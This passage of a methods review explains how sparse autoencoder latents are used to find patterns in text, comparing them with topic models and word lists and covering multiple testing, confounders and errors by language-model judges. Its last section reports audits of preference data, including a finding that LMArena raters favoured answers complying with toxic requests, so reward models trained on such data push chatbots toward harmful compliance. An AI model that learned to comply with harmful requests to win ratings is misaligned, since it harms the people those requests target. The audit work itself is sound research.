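Fitting the model means inferring the topics and proportions from the words, without using word order. The analyst chooses the number of topics and usually reads each topic's most probable words to name it.

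The structural topic model of Roberts and colleagues adds covariates, which are recorded facts about each document, such as its date or the speaker's party. Both the topic proportions and the words within a topic can depend on these covariates. Fitting the model can therefore include estimating how much more one party talks about energy.

BERTopic, the clustering method from the earlier experiments, assigns each document to at most one cluster and normally describes each cluster by words that are unusually common in it. TopicGPT (Pham et al., 2024) prompts a language model to propose topics and assign them to documents.

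An invented sentence from a speech shows how the methods differ: "While families choose between heating and groceries, oil companies are posting record profits."

| Method | Possible result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word comparison | one use each of "oil companies" and "record profits" | whether the speaker approves |
| Word list | no negative words | the criticism, which no single word expresses |
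| LDA | part energy, part family budgets | the criticism and the contrast |
| Structural topic model | the same mixture, related to the speaker's party | the criticism and the contrast |
| BERTopic | one cluster, such as energy prices | any second theme |
| Language-model topics | a written topic, such as "energy costs" | whatever the prompt did not ask for |
| SAE | an active latent for criticism of oil companies | any concept without a latent |

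### Speeches and headlines

Gentzkow and colleagues (2016) published two- and three-word phrases that mark a speaker in Congress as a Republican or a Democrat, 150 for each party. Movva and colleagues counted these phrases in their own speech data and predicted the speaker's party from the counts with an AUC of 0.61. They had HypotheSAEs generate 100 hypotheses instead of the usual 20. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant in a regression that included the counts.

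The hypotheses contain information that the phrases don't. But 300 phrases from an earlier study are a modest baseline, and a regression on thousands of words and phrases might have performed closer to the hypotheses. Some of the gain may also come from the judge's reading of the speeches.

The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. "Oil companies" was one of the phrases typical of Democrats, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone what Democrats thought of the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies or the industry's practices. Another hypothesis was that the speaker criticises how the government allocates resources, contrasting needs at home with actions abroad. It had no obvious counterpart among short phrases.

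Even when an SAE gives a clearer hypothesis than a phrase does, that hypothesis can mislead in the same way. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* cites a finding by Taddy (2013) that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. An SAE latent for national parks would predict party for the same reason.

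Robertson and colleagues (2023) used word lists to show that negative words in Upworthy headlines increase clicks and positive words reduce them. Movva and colleagues later found more specific patterns in the same direction. Headlines that evoke discomfort or embarrassment or confront offensive behaviour won more often, while headlines about helping a community won less often. Banerjee and Urminsky (2024) had also linked clicks to a list of emotionally intense words, and the closest SAE hypothesis was about surprise and shock.

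An editor can do more with these specific findings than with the advice to "use negative words". The findings also suggest that negativity doesn't always help, because headlines about environmental problems won less often even though many presumably contain negative words. However, Movva and colleagues compared the findings only by their wording. They did not report a regression with both the word-list scores and the hypotheses, so it is unclear how much of the word-list effect the hypotheses explain.

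*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAE latents with a stronger set of counts for distinguishing AI-written from human-written text. It trains a lasso on the same texts with each set of features. The baseline uses more than 930 counted features, including punctuation marks, parts of speech, function words and emojis, while the alternative uses the latents of a general-purpose SAE.

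On a varied test set that differed from the training texts, the SAE latents reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for word counts. Both were almost perfect on academic peer reviews. The SAE helped when the genres and AI models varied, but word counts were enough when every text belonged to one narrow genre.

### Why an SAE resembles a topic model

LDA and an SAE both describe a text as a combination of a few components from a shared list. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* formalises this connection with a version of LDA that generates embeddings. As in LDA, each document has topic proportions θ, but the model draws a small vector in place of each word. Each vector points roughly in its topic's direction, and the document's embedding is the sum of these vectors plus noise.

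The derivation assumes that each document has a very large number of tiny contributions, that all contributions from one topic point in the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding x is then Wa plus noise of variance σ², where W has one column per topic. The vector a equals sθ, the total strength s divided among the topics.

Suppose also that every mixture of topics is equally likely in advance and that s follows an exponential distribution with rate β. The most probable a, given the embedding, is the one that minimises

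(1/2σ²) ‖x − Wa‖² + β‖a‖₁

subject to no entry of a being negative. The second term comes from the exponential distribution, which contributes βs, and the entries of a add up to s. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where W is the decoder and λ = 2σ²β. Each latent is a topic, and its activation is the amount of that topic in the text.

The match is less exact than it looks from the final formula. One step requires κ, a parameter proportional to the expected total strength, to be large so that the contributions closely reflect θ, but the L1 penalty appears only when κ is 1. For TopK SAEs, the type Movva and colleagues used, the derivation is explicitly approximate because an exact solution would require searching every combination of active topics.

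The result still offers a way to think of latents as themes that combine to describe a text, rather than as switches for controlling a model. This fits the poor steering results described earlier. "Theme" is meant broadly here, because embeddings also encode sentiment, style and length. A latent can therefore track surprise or sarcasm, which few people would call topics.

### Which topics are better

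The same paper compared SAEs with eight neural topic models. It trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on each of five text datasets, estimated which words go with each latent, then merged latents with similar words into between 50 and 500 topics.

One test measured coherence by showing a language model five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and asking it to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the model found the intruder 54% of the time for the SAE's topics and 45% for the best competing method's. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The merging step may explain some of the SAE's advantage, since it groups latents by the similarity of their words. The comparison did not include LDA or BERTopic, the two most familiar methods.

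Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, adapted three existing topic models to use latents from an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B in place of words. For LDA, they counted the tokens in each document on which each latent was strongly active, then ran the model on those counts as if the latents were words. They adapted BERTopic and the embedded topic model (ETM) in a similar way. They described each topic by the labels of its top latents instead of its top words.

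For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, LDA found a religious topic both when run on words and when run on SAE latents. The other topics from words were broad poetic themes, while those from latents included one about history and civic life and one about race and cultural identity.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read documents and choose which of two models' topics described each one better. Across eight datasets, the latent version outscored the word version of the same model in 42 of 48 comparisons. Its lead was largest on short online comments, poems and stories. But on summaries of congressional bills, word lists beat latent labels for all three models, apparently because the precise vocabulary of legislation was more informative than the labels.

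The researchers also asked 68 people to rank topics for Wikipedia articles and poems. Participants saw each topic as a list of words, a list of latent labels, or a one-sentence summary that GPT-4.1 had written from one of these lists. The table gives the best word-based and latent-based scores on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Texts and format | Best word-based model | Best latent-based model |
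|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, lists | 1550 | 1657 |
| Poems, lists | 1525 | 1627 |
| Wikipedia, summaries | 1574 | 1585 |
| Poems, summaries | 1592 | 1561 |

The latent-based models led by more than 100 points when topics were shown as word lists. With summaries, this lead nearly disappeared for Wikipedia and reversed for poems, though not by a statistically significant margin. The exception was ETM, whose latent version kept a clear lead over its word version. Much of the benefit of latents in this study therefore seems to come from describing topics in phrases instead of single words. An analyst could get that benefit by asking a language model to summarise LDA's topics.

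GPT-4.1 favoured latents more than the participants did. With summaries, it put the best latent-based model ahead by 77 points on Wikipedia articles and 68 on poems. This is a reason for caution about results on the datasets that only GPT-4.1 judged.

GPT-4.1 rated how closely the items within each topic were related. Word-based models scored highest on all five standard datasets, with BERTopic first on four, while latent-based models scored highest on the comments, poems and stories. The two kinds of model found different topics in the comments and poems, where almost none of the latent-based LDA topics closely tracked a word-based one across documents. On bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% did.

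None of these tests measures whether the topics match categories that people assigned. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) ran LDA on the latents of SAEs trained on text embeddings and compared the resulting topics with human labels. The table shows F1 scores pooled over all documents.

| Method | Newsgroup posts | Scientific abstracts | Reuters news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on words | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
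| Best of five neural topic models | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| LDA on latents | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Better embeddings do not fully explain the improvement on newsgroup posts, because four of the neural models used the same embeddings and scored at most 0.55. On Reuters news, ordinary LDA scored highest. Its advantage came from common categories, and latents scored slightly higher than LDA when every category counted equally.

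Joh and Yu also found that different SAE settings gave the best topics and the best labels. On newsgroup posts, raising the number of active latents per text from 8 to 32 increased the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the share of latents with a reliable label from 35% to 14%. Discarding the latents without reliable labels generally made the topics worse. Similarly, keeping only well-labelled latents lowered the AI-text detector's AUC on the varied test set from 0.94 to 0.88.

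They solved this by using one SAE to estimate the topics and another to describe them. For a newsgroup topic on politics, the most distinctive words suggested the name "Gun rights", while the latents suggested "American culture wars", which also covered posts about sexuality and morality. A language model given sample documents named a Reuters topic "Ecuador oil crisis", while the latents suggested the broader "OPEC oil market". These are individual examples, and nobody rated the names systematically.

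### What the older methods do better

A latent's label is harder to check than a word count, which anyone can verify by finding the words in the text, and a wrong label can look plausible. In one of Zheng and colleagues' topics, the documents were about the Armenian genocide, but one of the top latents had a label about Azerbaijani music and instruments. They used a language model to remove such labels, and had to filter out thousands of latents that represented grammar, formatting and other irrelevant properties before the topic models worked well.

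Word lists are also reproducible. The same list will give the same score on any computer in ten years' time, whereas a company may change or withdraw the language model used to score a hypothesis. Topic models are less reproducible than word lists, because LDA can produce different topics each time it runs. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, LDA was more stable on latents than on words. But every run used the same ready-made SAE, so the tests did not cover the variation from training a new one.

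Counting is still cheaper and faster, although the difference matters mainly for large collections. A laptop can count 300 phrases in the held-out speeches almost instantly and for free, whereas having a judge test 20 hypotheses on them costs about $22. Zheng and colleagues' reader model processed 7.6 Wikipedia articles per second on a high-end graphics processor, a rate at which their 14,290 articles take about half an hour.

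An established word list also makes studies comparable, because two teams that use the same LIWC category are measuring the same thing. Both can also draw on earlier work that compared the category with human judgements. An SAE trained on one team's headlines, however, produces latents that no other study has used. The team can share the resulting hypothesis as a sentence, but must then validate the judge that applies it to texts.

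Word lists make many mistakes, but the mistakes are predictable. A list of positive words will count "happy" in "not happy" and miss sarcasm. An analyst can search for negations to estimate how often they cause miscounts. A language model handles most such cases correctly, but its remaining errors are harder to anticipate and may depend on the prompt, the subject or the writer's dialect.

Structural topic models have the advantage of estimating topics and their relationship to covariates together, whereas HypotheSAEs can take covariates into account only after training the SAE.

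Researchers have to choose a text measure whichever method they use. *Which Text Matters* (2026) points out that the candidate measures for a regression are correlated but not interchangeable. The same is true of SAE hypotheses, since two reasonable labels for one latent can give different results. Because older measures are easy to compute, an analyst can include them in the final regression, as Movva and colleagues did with the phrases from Congress. If a hypothesis adds nothing to a regression that already includes word counts, the analyst probably didn't need an SAE to find the pattern.

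## Statistical inference: many tests, confounders and reversed effects

If a researcher compares two collections of texts that do not differ and tests each of 10,000 latents at the usual 5% level, about 500 latents will appear to differ by chance. If 100 latents did differ and the tests detected all of them, about 495 of the 595 positive results, or 83%, would still be false. Jacob Carlson gives this calculation in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, an econometrics paper first drafted in October 2025 and revised in November 2026.

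Choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same texts also exaggerates its effect. With 500 texts per collection and a concept present in 20% of them, the difference between the collections has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Among 10,000 independent latents that are each this common, the largest difference would be about 10 points by chance alone. An analyst who picked that latent would report a difference of about 10 points, but the expected difference on new texts would be zero.

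Dell and Rambachan cite a text-comparison pipeline that generated 3,296 candidate hypotheses, of which only 13 survived correction for multiple testing. They recommend a strict "firewall" between the texts used to generate hypotheses and those used to test them. HypotheSAEs searches one part of the data for hypotheses and tests about 20 on the rest. Carlson skips the search, tests every latent, and corrects for the thousands of tests.

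### Testing every latent

Carlson converts each text into a binarised SAE embedding, as in dataset diffing. The SAE must be trained on other data, because fitting the concepts to the texts under study would breach the firewall. Carlson also avoids preselecting latents by how well they predict the outcome, since this could discard a latent that an experiment strongly affected but that explains little of the overall variation.

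The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false finding, which is very strict when there are thousands of tests. Carlson instead controls the k-familywise error rate (k-FWER), the probability of k or more false findings. With k = 5 and a 5% level, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more. The threshold comes from a simulation called a bootstrap:

1. For each latent, divide the estimated difference by its standard error.
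2. Draw a random number for each text and multiply all of that text's deviations from the average by it. Recomputing the statistics shows how large they would be if no latent had an effect, while preserving the correlations between latents.
3. Record the kth largest statistic, ignoring signs, and repeat many times.
4. Set the threshold at the value that the kth largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

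The results also give an upper bound on the share of findings that are false. If the procedure yields R findings with k = 5, then at most four are false, with 95% confidence. If the analyst adds the next q strongest latents and assumes that all q are false, the false share is at most (4 + q)/(R + q). With 162 findings and a limit of 10%, the analyst can add 13 latents, for a total of 175 with at most 17 false. With 17 findings, four false ones would be 24%, so no set of findings can meet the 10% limit.

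The theory guarantees control of the error rate only for large samples and small k. To check a particular dataset, an analyst can assign its texts to treatment and control groups at random, so that every finding is false, and see whether the procedure yields too many findings. In Carlson's simulations with random assignment, the error rate exceeded 5% only with 150 texts and k = 1. In most other settings the procedure was too conservative, possibly because many latents are rare.

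*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits the expected share of false findings by using "knockoffs", synthetic copies of the latents that have the same correlations but no link to the outcome. A latent counts as a finding only if its regression coefficient exceeds its copy's by a sufficient margin. With the limit set at 10%, this method selected 129 of 512 latents for predicting the sentiment of 4,096 film-review excerpts. But the method needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which could exclude rare but important concepts. Enkhbayar also approximated the latents by a normal distribution, which fits poorly because most of their values are zero.

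### What the tests found

Carlson reanalysed four experiments and a survey. In each experiment, the researchers had randomly assigned people to conditions and collected their writing, so a difference in a latent between groups is an effect of the condition.

| Texts | Number | Latents tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation, after reading an expert account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
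| Explanations of inflation, after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses at why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails, with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |
| Survey answers on what causes high inflation | 428 | 1,173 | not reported | 186 |

In the first experiment, by Andre and colleagues, some participants read that pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The researchers had coded the answers by hand for 16 causes and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 points. A latent for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much.

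The hand-coding had also shown that mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9 points. No latent specifically about energy fell, but several about the war in Ukraine and international actors did, which suggests that participants were citing foreign causes less in general. New findings included more talk of greed and of President Biden taking office.

Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on defunding the police. They told participants that another person had joined a campaign against defunding, either before or after that person read an article supporting the campaign. Their comparison of phrases found more references to the article when the person had read it before joining. Carlson's tests replicated this and also found more references to academic credentials (up nearly 10 points) and to being persuaded (up just over 7). Bursztyn and colleagues had run further experiments to investigate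 both explanations.

The emails came from an experiment in which Noy and Zhang (2023) gave half the participants access to ChatGPT. Access cut writing time by 40% and raised quality ratings by 18%, but the experiment didn't show what had improved in the writing. Carlson found more reassuring and collaborative language, fewer exclamation marks and less informal wording. These are plausible reasons for the higher ratings, but the analysis didn't test whether they caused the increase. The 128 findings overlap heavily; three latents, for example, represent the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". The stricter count of 46 comes from only 138 emails, slightly fewer than the sample size at which error control failed in the simulations.

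Stantcheva's (2024) survey had no comparison group. The hypothesis tested was that nobody in the population mentions a given concept. A single mention refutes this, so the count of 186 means little. The estimated frequencies are more informative. More than a third of respondents expressed uncertainty or ignorance about the causes of inflation, a theme that the original keyword analysis had not coded.

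A language model labels only the latents that pass the test. A judge then applies the labels to the 10% to 20% of texts held back for scoring, and Carlson calls a label well-interpreted if the judge agrees with the latent on more than 75% of these texts. This is a weak requirement for rare latents. If a latent is active on 8% of texts, a label that fits no text at all still agrees with the latent on 92% of them.

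Nor does the limit on false findings cover the labels, because the tests use only the latents.

### Confounders and reversed effects

A difference can be statistically sound and still mislead. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Republican speech chunks are procedural, compared with 200 of 1,000 Democratic ones, and half of each party's procedural chunks contain "I ask unanimous consent", while no other chunks do. The phrase then appears in 20% of Republican chunks and 10% of Democratic ones, even though the parties use it equally often in procedural business. The type of speech is a confounder because it is related to both the phrase and the party, and here it accounts for the whole difference.

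An overall comparison can also hide a difference that changes direction. In this invented example, each party criticised government spending mainly when the other was in power, and gave 500 speeches in each period.

| Speeches that criticise spending | Party A | Party B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election (A in power) | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| After the election (B in power) | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
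| All speeches | 20% | 20% | 0 |

If 90% of the speeches came from before the election, the overall figures would be 12% and 28%. An analyst would then report a 16-point difference that has the wrong sign for the later period.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) offers two remedies. Both change only the lasso step that selects latents, and both require the researcher to name the covariate, such as a speech's period or type.

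The first remedy adds interaction terms. For each latent z and covariate c, the regression includes their product:

y = βz + δc + γzc

In the example, y is 1 if party A gave the speech, z is 1 if the speech criticises spending, and c is 1 if it came after the election. Before the election, party A gave 25% of the speeches with criticism and 56% of those without, so β is −0.31. Afterwards the figures were 75% and 44%, a difference of +0.31, so γ is +0.62. A lasso can select the latent for its large γ even if the latent has no overall effect.

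The second remedy, demeaning, subtracts each group's average from both the latent and the outcome, so that the lasso compares only texts within the same group. In the procedural example, this removes the link between the phrase and the party. Reweighting then makes each group count equally, whatever its size. But demeaning assumes that an effect has the same direction in every group, so in the spending example the two periods would still cancel out.

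Xu, Liu and Ai tested both remedies on the congressional bills described earlier, which had planted differences. In the imbalanced version, bills on social policy made up 35% of one collection and 65% of the other, and only differences within the social-policy topics counted. In the reversed version, the planted subtopics swapped collections after 2011.

| Method | Imbalanced: similarity | F1 | Reversed: similarity | F1 |
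|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lasso | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Interaction terms | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Demeaning | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling (examples sorted by the true difference) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Floor (bills split at random) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

On the imbalanced bills, the plain lasso did no better than the floor, while demeaning with reweighting almost reached the ceiling in similarity. Part of this gain comes from how the team defined the groups. Each of the three social-policy topics was its own group, and all the other bills formed a fourth. Weighting the groups equally therefore raised social policy's share of the analysis from half to three quarters.

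Interaction terms helped only with the reversal. They add a column for every pair of latent and covariate, and each column is nonzero only when the latent is active and the covariate applies, which leaves little data for estimating its effect. GPT-4.1, given sample bills with their topics, reached a similarity of only 0.14 on the imbalanced bills, and the newer GPT-5.4 was not consistently better.

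The team used demeaning with reweighting on real data because earlier work suggests that reversals are rare. For speeches in Congress, the covariate was whether a chunk discussed policy or only procedure. Eight of the ten hypotheses, including three about procedure, matched those from the plain lasso. Adjustment doesn't remove hypotheses about procedure if the parties also differ within the procedural chunks.

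The two hypotheses found only after adjustment were about border security and good economic statistics. Experts rated their helpfulness at 3.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for the two that only the plain lasso found. The gap was in the same direction for the mathematics lessons described earlier.

The experts also rated how much they learned from seeing each hypothesis broken down by the covariate. The hypotheses found only after adjustment scored higher for lessons (3.50 against 2.33) but lower for speeches (1.50 against 2.50). The speech hypotheses scored lower partly because they were so obviously about policy that the breakdown added little. For any covariate, an analyst can check each hypothesis within each group, which also reveals any reversed effects.

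Sometimes the text itself is the confounder. For example, a paper's content may affect both its review process and whether a journal accepts it. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to adjust for such content. In tests with simulated effects and yes-or-no confounders, its estimates were closer to the true effect than those from alternative methods.

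### Errors by the LLM judge

HypotheSAEs and dataset diffing both treat the judge's labels as correct, so their p-values account for random variation in which texts were sampled but not for the judge's mistakes.

Like an unfaithful label, the judge's mistakes usually make an effect look smaller if they are unrelated to the outcome. For example, suppose 10% of headlines contain a concept, and the judge marks 90% of these and 5% of the others as containing it. A true separation score of 0.16 would then shrink to about 0.10.

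Mistakes that differ between groups are worse because they can create a false effect. In the next invented example, both collections contain the concept equally often, but the judge has more false positives in B.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain the concept | 20% | 20% |
| Share of these that the judge marks | 90% | 90% |
| Share of other texts that the judge marks | 5% | 10% |
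| All texts that the judge marks | 22% | 26% |

The judge is right 92% of the time, yet it produces a 4-point difference where none exists. With 5,000 texts per collection, this difference is more than four standard errors from zero and would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Collecting more texts would only make the false finding look more certain. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that annotation errors can bias results even when accuracy exceeds 90%.

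The estimated difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the judge's average error in the first group minus its average error in the second. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that the estimate can be wrong even when the errors average zero overall. If they average +δ/2 in the first group and −δ/2 in the second, the estimate is off by δ.

The result can also depend on which model is the judge. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that language models disagree and so make different errors, which can lead to different estimates from the same texts. Repeating the final test with a second judge is a simple check, though it won't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

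A more reliable solution is to have people label a random sample of the texts. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the estimate for the whole collection. In the example, the errors are +2 points in A and +6 in B, so both corrected figures are 20%. However, the sample gives only an estimate of these errors. With 200 human labels per collection, the correction to the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is too large to confirm a small effect.

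*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that uncorrected language model annotations led to false positives 30% to 38% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. One correction method restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and effects that were missed or had the wrong sign.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. Analysts can use these labels to correct their estimates with the Python package ppi_py or the R package dsl, both described in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the LLM judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers can affect the precision of the corrected estimates. *Debiased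 Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* presents a method that needs no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect labels per text, which can come from different language models.

Carlson's tests avoid this problem because they use the latents' recorded activity instead of a judge's marks. The problem returns when the researcher describes a finding using the latent's label, since the label may not fit the latent equally well in both groups.

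### Splitting the data or testing everything

Splitting the data reduces the number of tests but leaves fewer texts for both the search and the final test. With a Bonferroni correction, an effect must be 3.0 standard errors from zero to pass one of 20 tests, and 4.6 to pass one of 10,000. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of texts, so 20 tests on held-out texts are as demanding as 10,000 tests on the full dataset if the analyst holds out about 44% of the texts. With only 20% held out, an effect must be about 1.5 times as large to pass as it would if the analyst tested every latent on all the texts. Setting k = 5 makes testing every latent even more sensitive.

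This comparison covers only the final test and assumes that the latent and the judge measure the concept equally well. Splitting lets the analyst test the hypothesis as a sentence and train an SAE on the texts used for the search. It also gives an unbiased estimate of each effect, provided the analyst reports all of them. Dell and Rambachan warn that if the analyst singles out the hypothesis that did best on the held-out texts, that hypothesis's estimate will be too high and will need its own correction.

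Cross-validation normally reduces the waste by rotating the held-out part, so that every text is used both to generate hypotheses and to test them. But each rotation may generate different hypotheses, so the analyst may have no single hypothesis whose results can be combined across rotations. Dell and Rambachan list the reuse of data as an open problem.

A single test can show whether two groups of texts differ at all. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes*, train a model to predict who received the treatment in an experiment from the outcomes. If it predicts better than chance on new cases, the treatment had some effect. Such a test can detect many small differences that no single latent would reveal, but it does not identify them.

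The better choice often depends on the size of the dataset. Holding out half of the 138 emails would have left 69 for finding hypotheses and 69 for testing them, so testing every latent makes more sense for a dataset that small. With more than 100,000 chunks, as for the speeches in Congress, splitting leaves plenty of data for both steps.

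## Audits of human preference data and reward models

To train a chatbot, developers need to know which answers people like. They collect preference data, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Raters can't judge every answer that a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. If answers A and B have rewards r₁ and r₂, the usual assumption is

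Pr(A chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

so A has a 73% chance of winning if its reward is higher by 1. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high rewards. If raters favour something for a bad reason, the reward model can learn it and pass it on to the chatbot.

Developers can test for biases they suspect, such as a preference for long answers. To find other biases, they need to search for unknown concepts that predict the rater's choice.

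### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to human preference data. It distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the ways the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer raters chose. For example, if both answers in every pair used bullet points, the data could not show whether people like bullet points.

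The method, WIMHF, embeds both answers, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 latents, with about four active for an average pair, because two answers to the same prompt usually differ in only a few ways. Across a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 largest latent values, so a pair of very different answers can have more than four active latents.

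The latents can be negative, unlike those in an ordinary SAE, which sets negative values to zero. For a latent that tracks emojis, a positive value means that answer A uses more of them, and a negative value means that answer B does. When the team used an ordinary SAE, the SAE wasted latents by learning the same concept twice, once for each answer.

GPT-5 writes five candidate labels for each latent, each based on five pairs with high values. For each label, GPT-5-mini then picks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better, or picks neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the latent's values. The team keeps the label with the highest fidelity, and discards the latent if the correlation is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

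This threshold is low. With 300 pairs and 32 latents, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in the latent. A weak label does more harm here than in HypotheSAEs because the next step uses the latents themselves instead of a judge's marks.

That step is a regression for each labelled latent:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the latent's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. Including length prevents a latent from looking important only because it is active on longer answers. The team reports each result as a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the concept with pairs where B does. The order of the answers is random, so a change of −30 points means that answers with the concept win about 35% of the time and their rivals 65%.

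### How much of the choices the latents explain

The team applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how well different models predicted raters' choices on five of these datasets, measured by AUC.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Latents | Embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | visitors to a website that compares chatbots | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
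| PRISM | participants born in 75 countries | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | people discussing values with a chatbot | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | upvotes on comments | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | raters of helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |

Across these five datasets, the latents achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. Even on LMArena, the latents are weak predictors of any single choice, and the reward model is not much better. On HH-RLHF, most of the shortfall arises in the step from the reward model to the embeddings, before the SAE is applied.

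Some of what raters like may be hard to put into words by any method, so a longer list of concepts might not fully explain their preferences. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled criteria from four discovery methods, including HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC, on 42 tasks such as predicting which papers a conference accepts. They also estimated how much the criteria they had missed would add. In every field, models trained directly on the texts still predicted better than the stated criteria. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but less in creative writing and peer review.

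As with headlines and reviews, the SAE helped mainly by producing latents that a language model could describe. Across the seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 latents had a label that passed the fidelity test. The average fell to 12.7 when Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE latents with the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and to 4.9 when they used 32 principal components.

On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 latents produced 72 distinct and well-labelled concepts, compared with 24 from the SAE with 32 latents. The team kept the smaller SAE because the extra concepts did not improve prediction, but an auditor looking for a rare and harmful preference might want them.

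Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 pairs, a judge compared the rater's explanation with the labels of the latents active on that pair. At least one label matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a list counted as a match with a latent for avoiding lists. Raters' explanations are also an imperfect standard. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the reasons PRISM participants gave reflected how they perceived an answer more than its measurable features.

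Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 concepts that significantly predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable, and 41 would help someone trying to understand what people prefer. The researchers did not rate concepts from any other method, so these figures can't show whether the SAE's concepts were better.

### What the audit found

The table shows some of the expressed preferences. The last column is the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the concept.

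| Dataset | Concept | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
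| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The first result is the most worrying. The team read the pairs with the highest values and found that raters nearly always chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that rightly refused it. LMArena's visitors also voted against answers that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and this preference persisted after the team removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

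Earlier work had shown that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. The audit suggests why and identifies the comparisons responsible. The team later relabelled those comparisons to retrain a reward model and recompute LMArena's rankings.

Other results confirmed what researchers already knew, such as that raters like direct answers and structured formatting. The two PRISM results are subtler, in that participants disliked both answers that declined to take any position on a controversial topic and answers that were too sure of one.

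The measurable preferences are informative even without the raters' choices. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that the developers had told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed in content, such as optimism or attention to social justice. A developer could check how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

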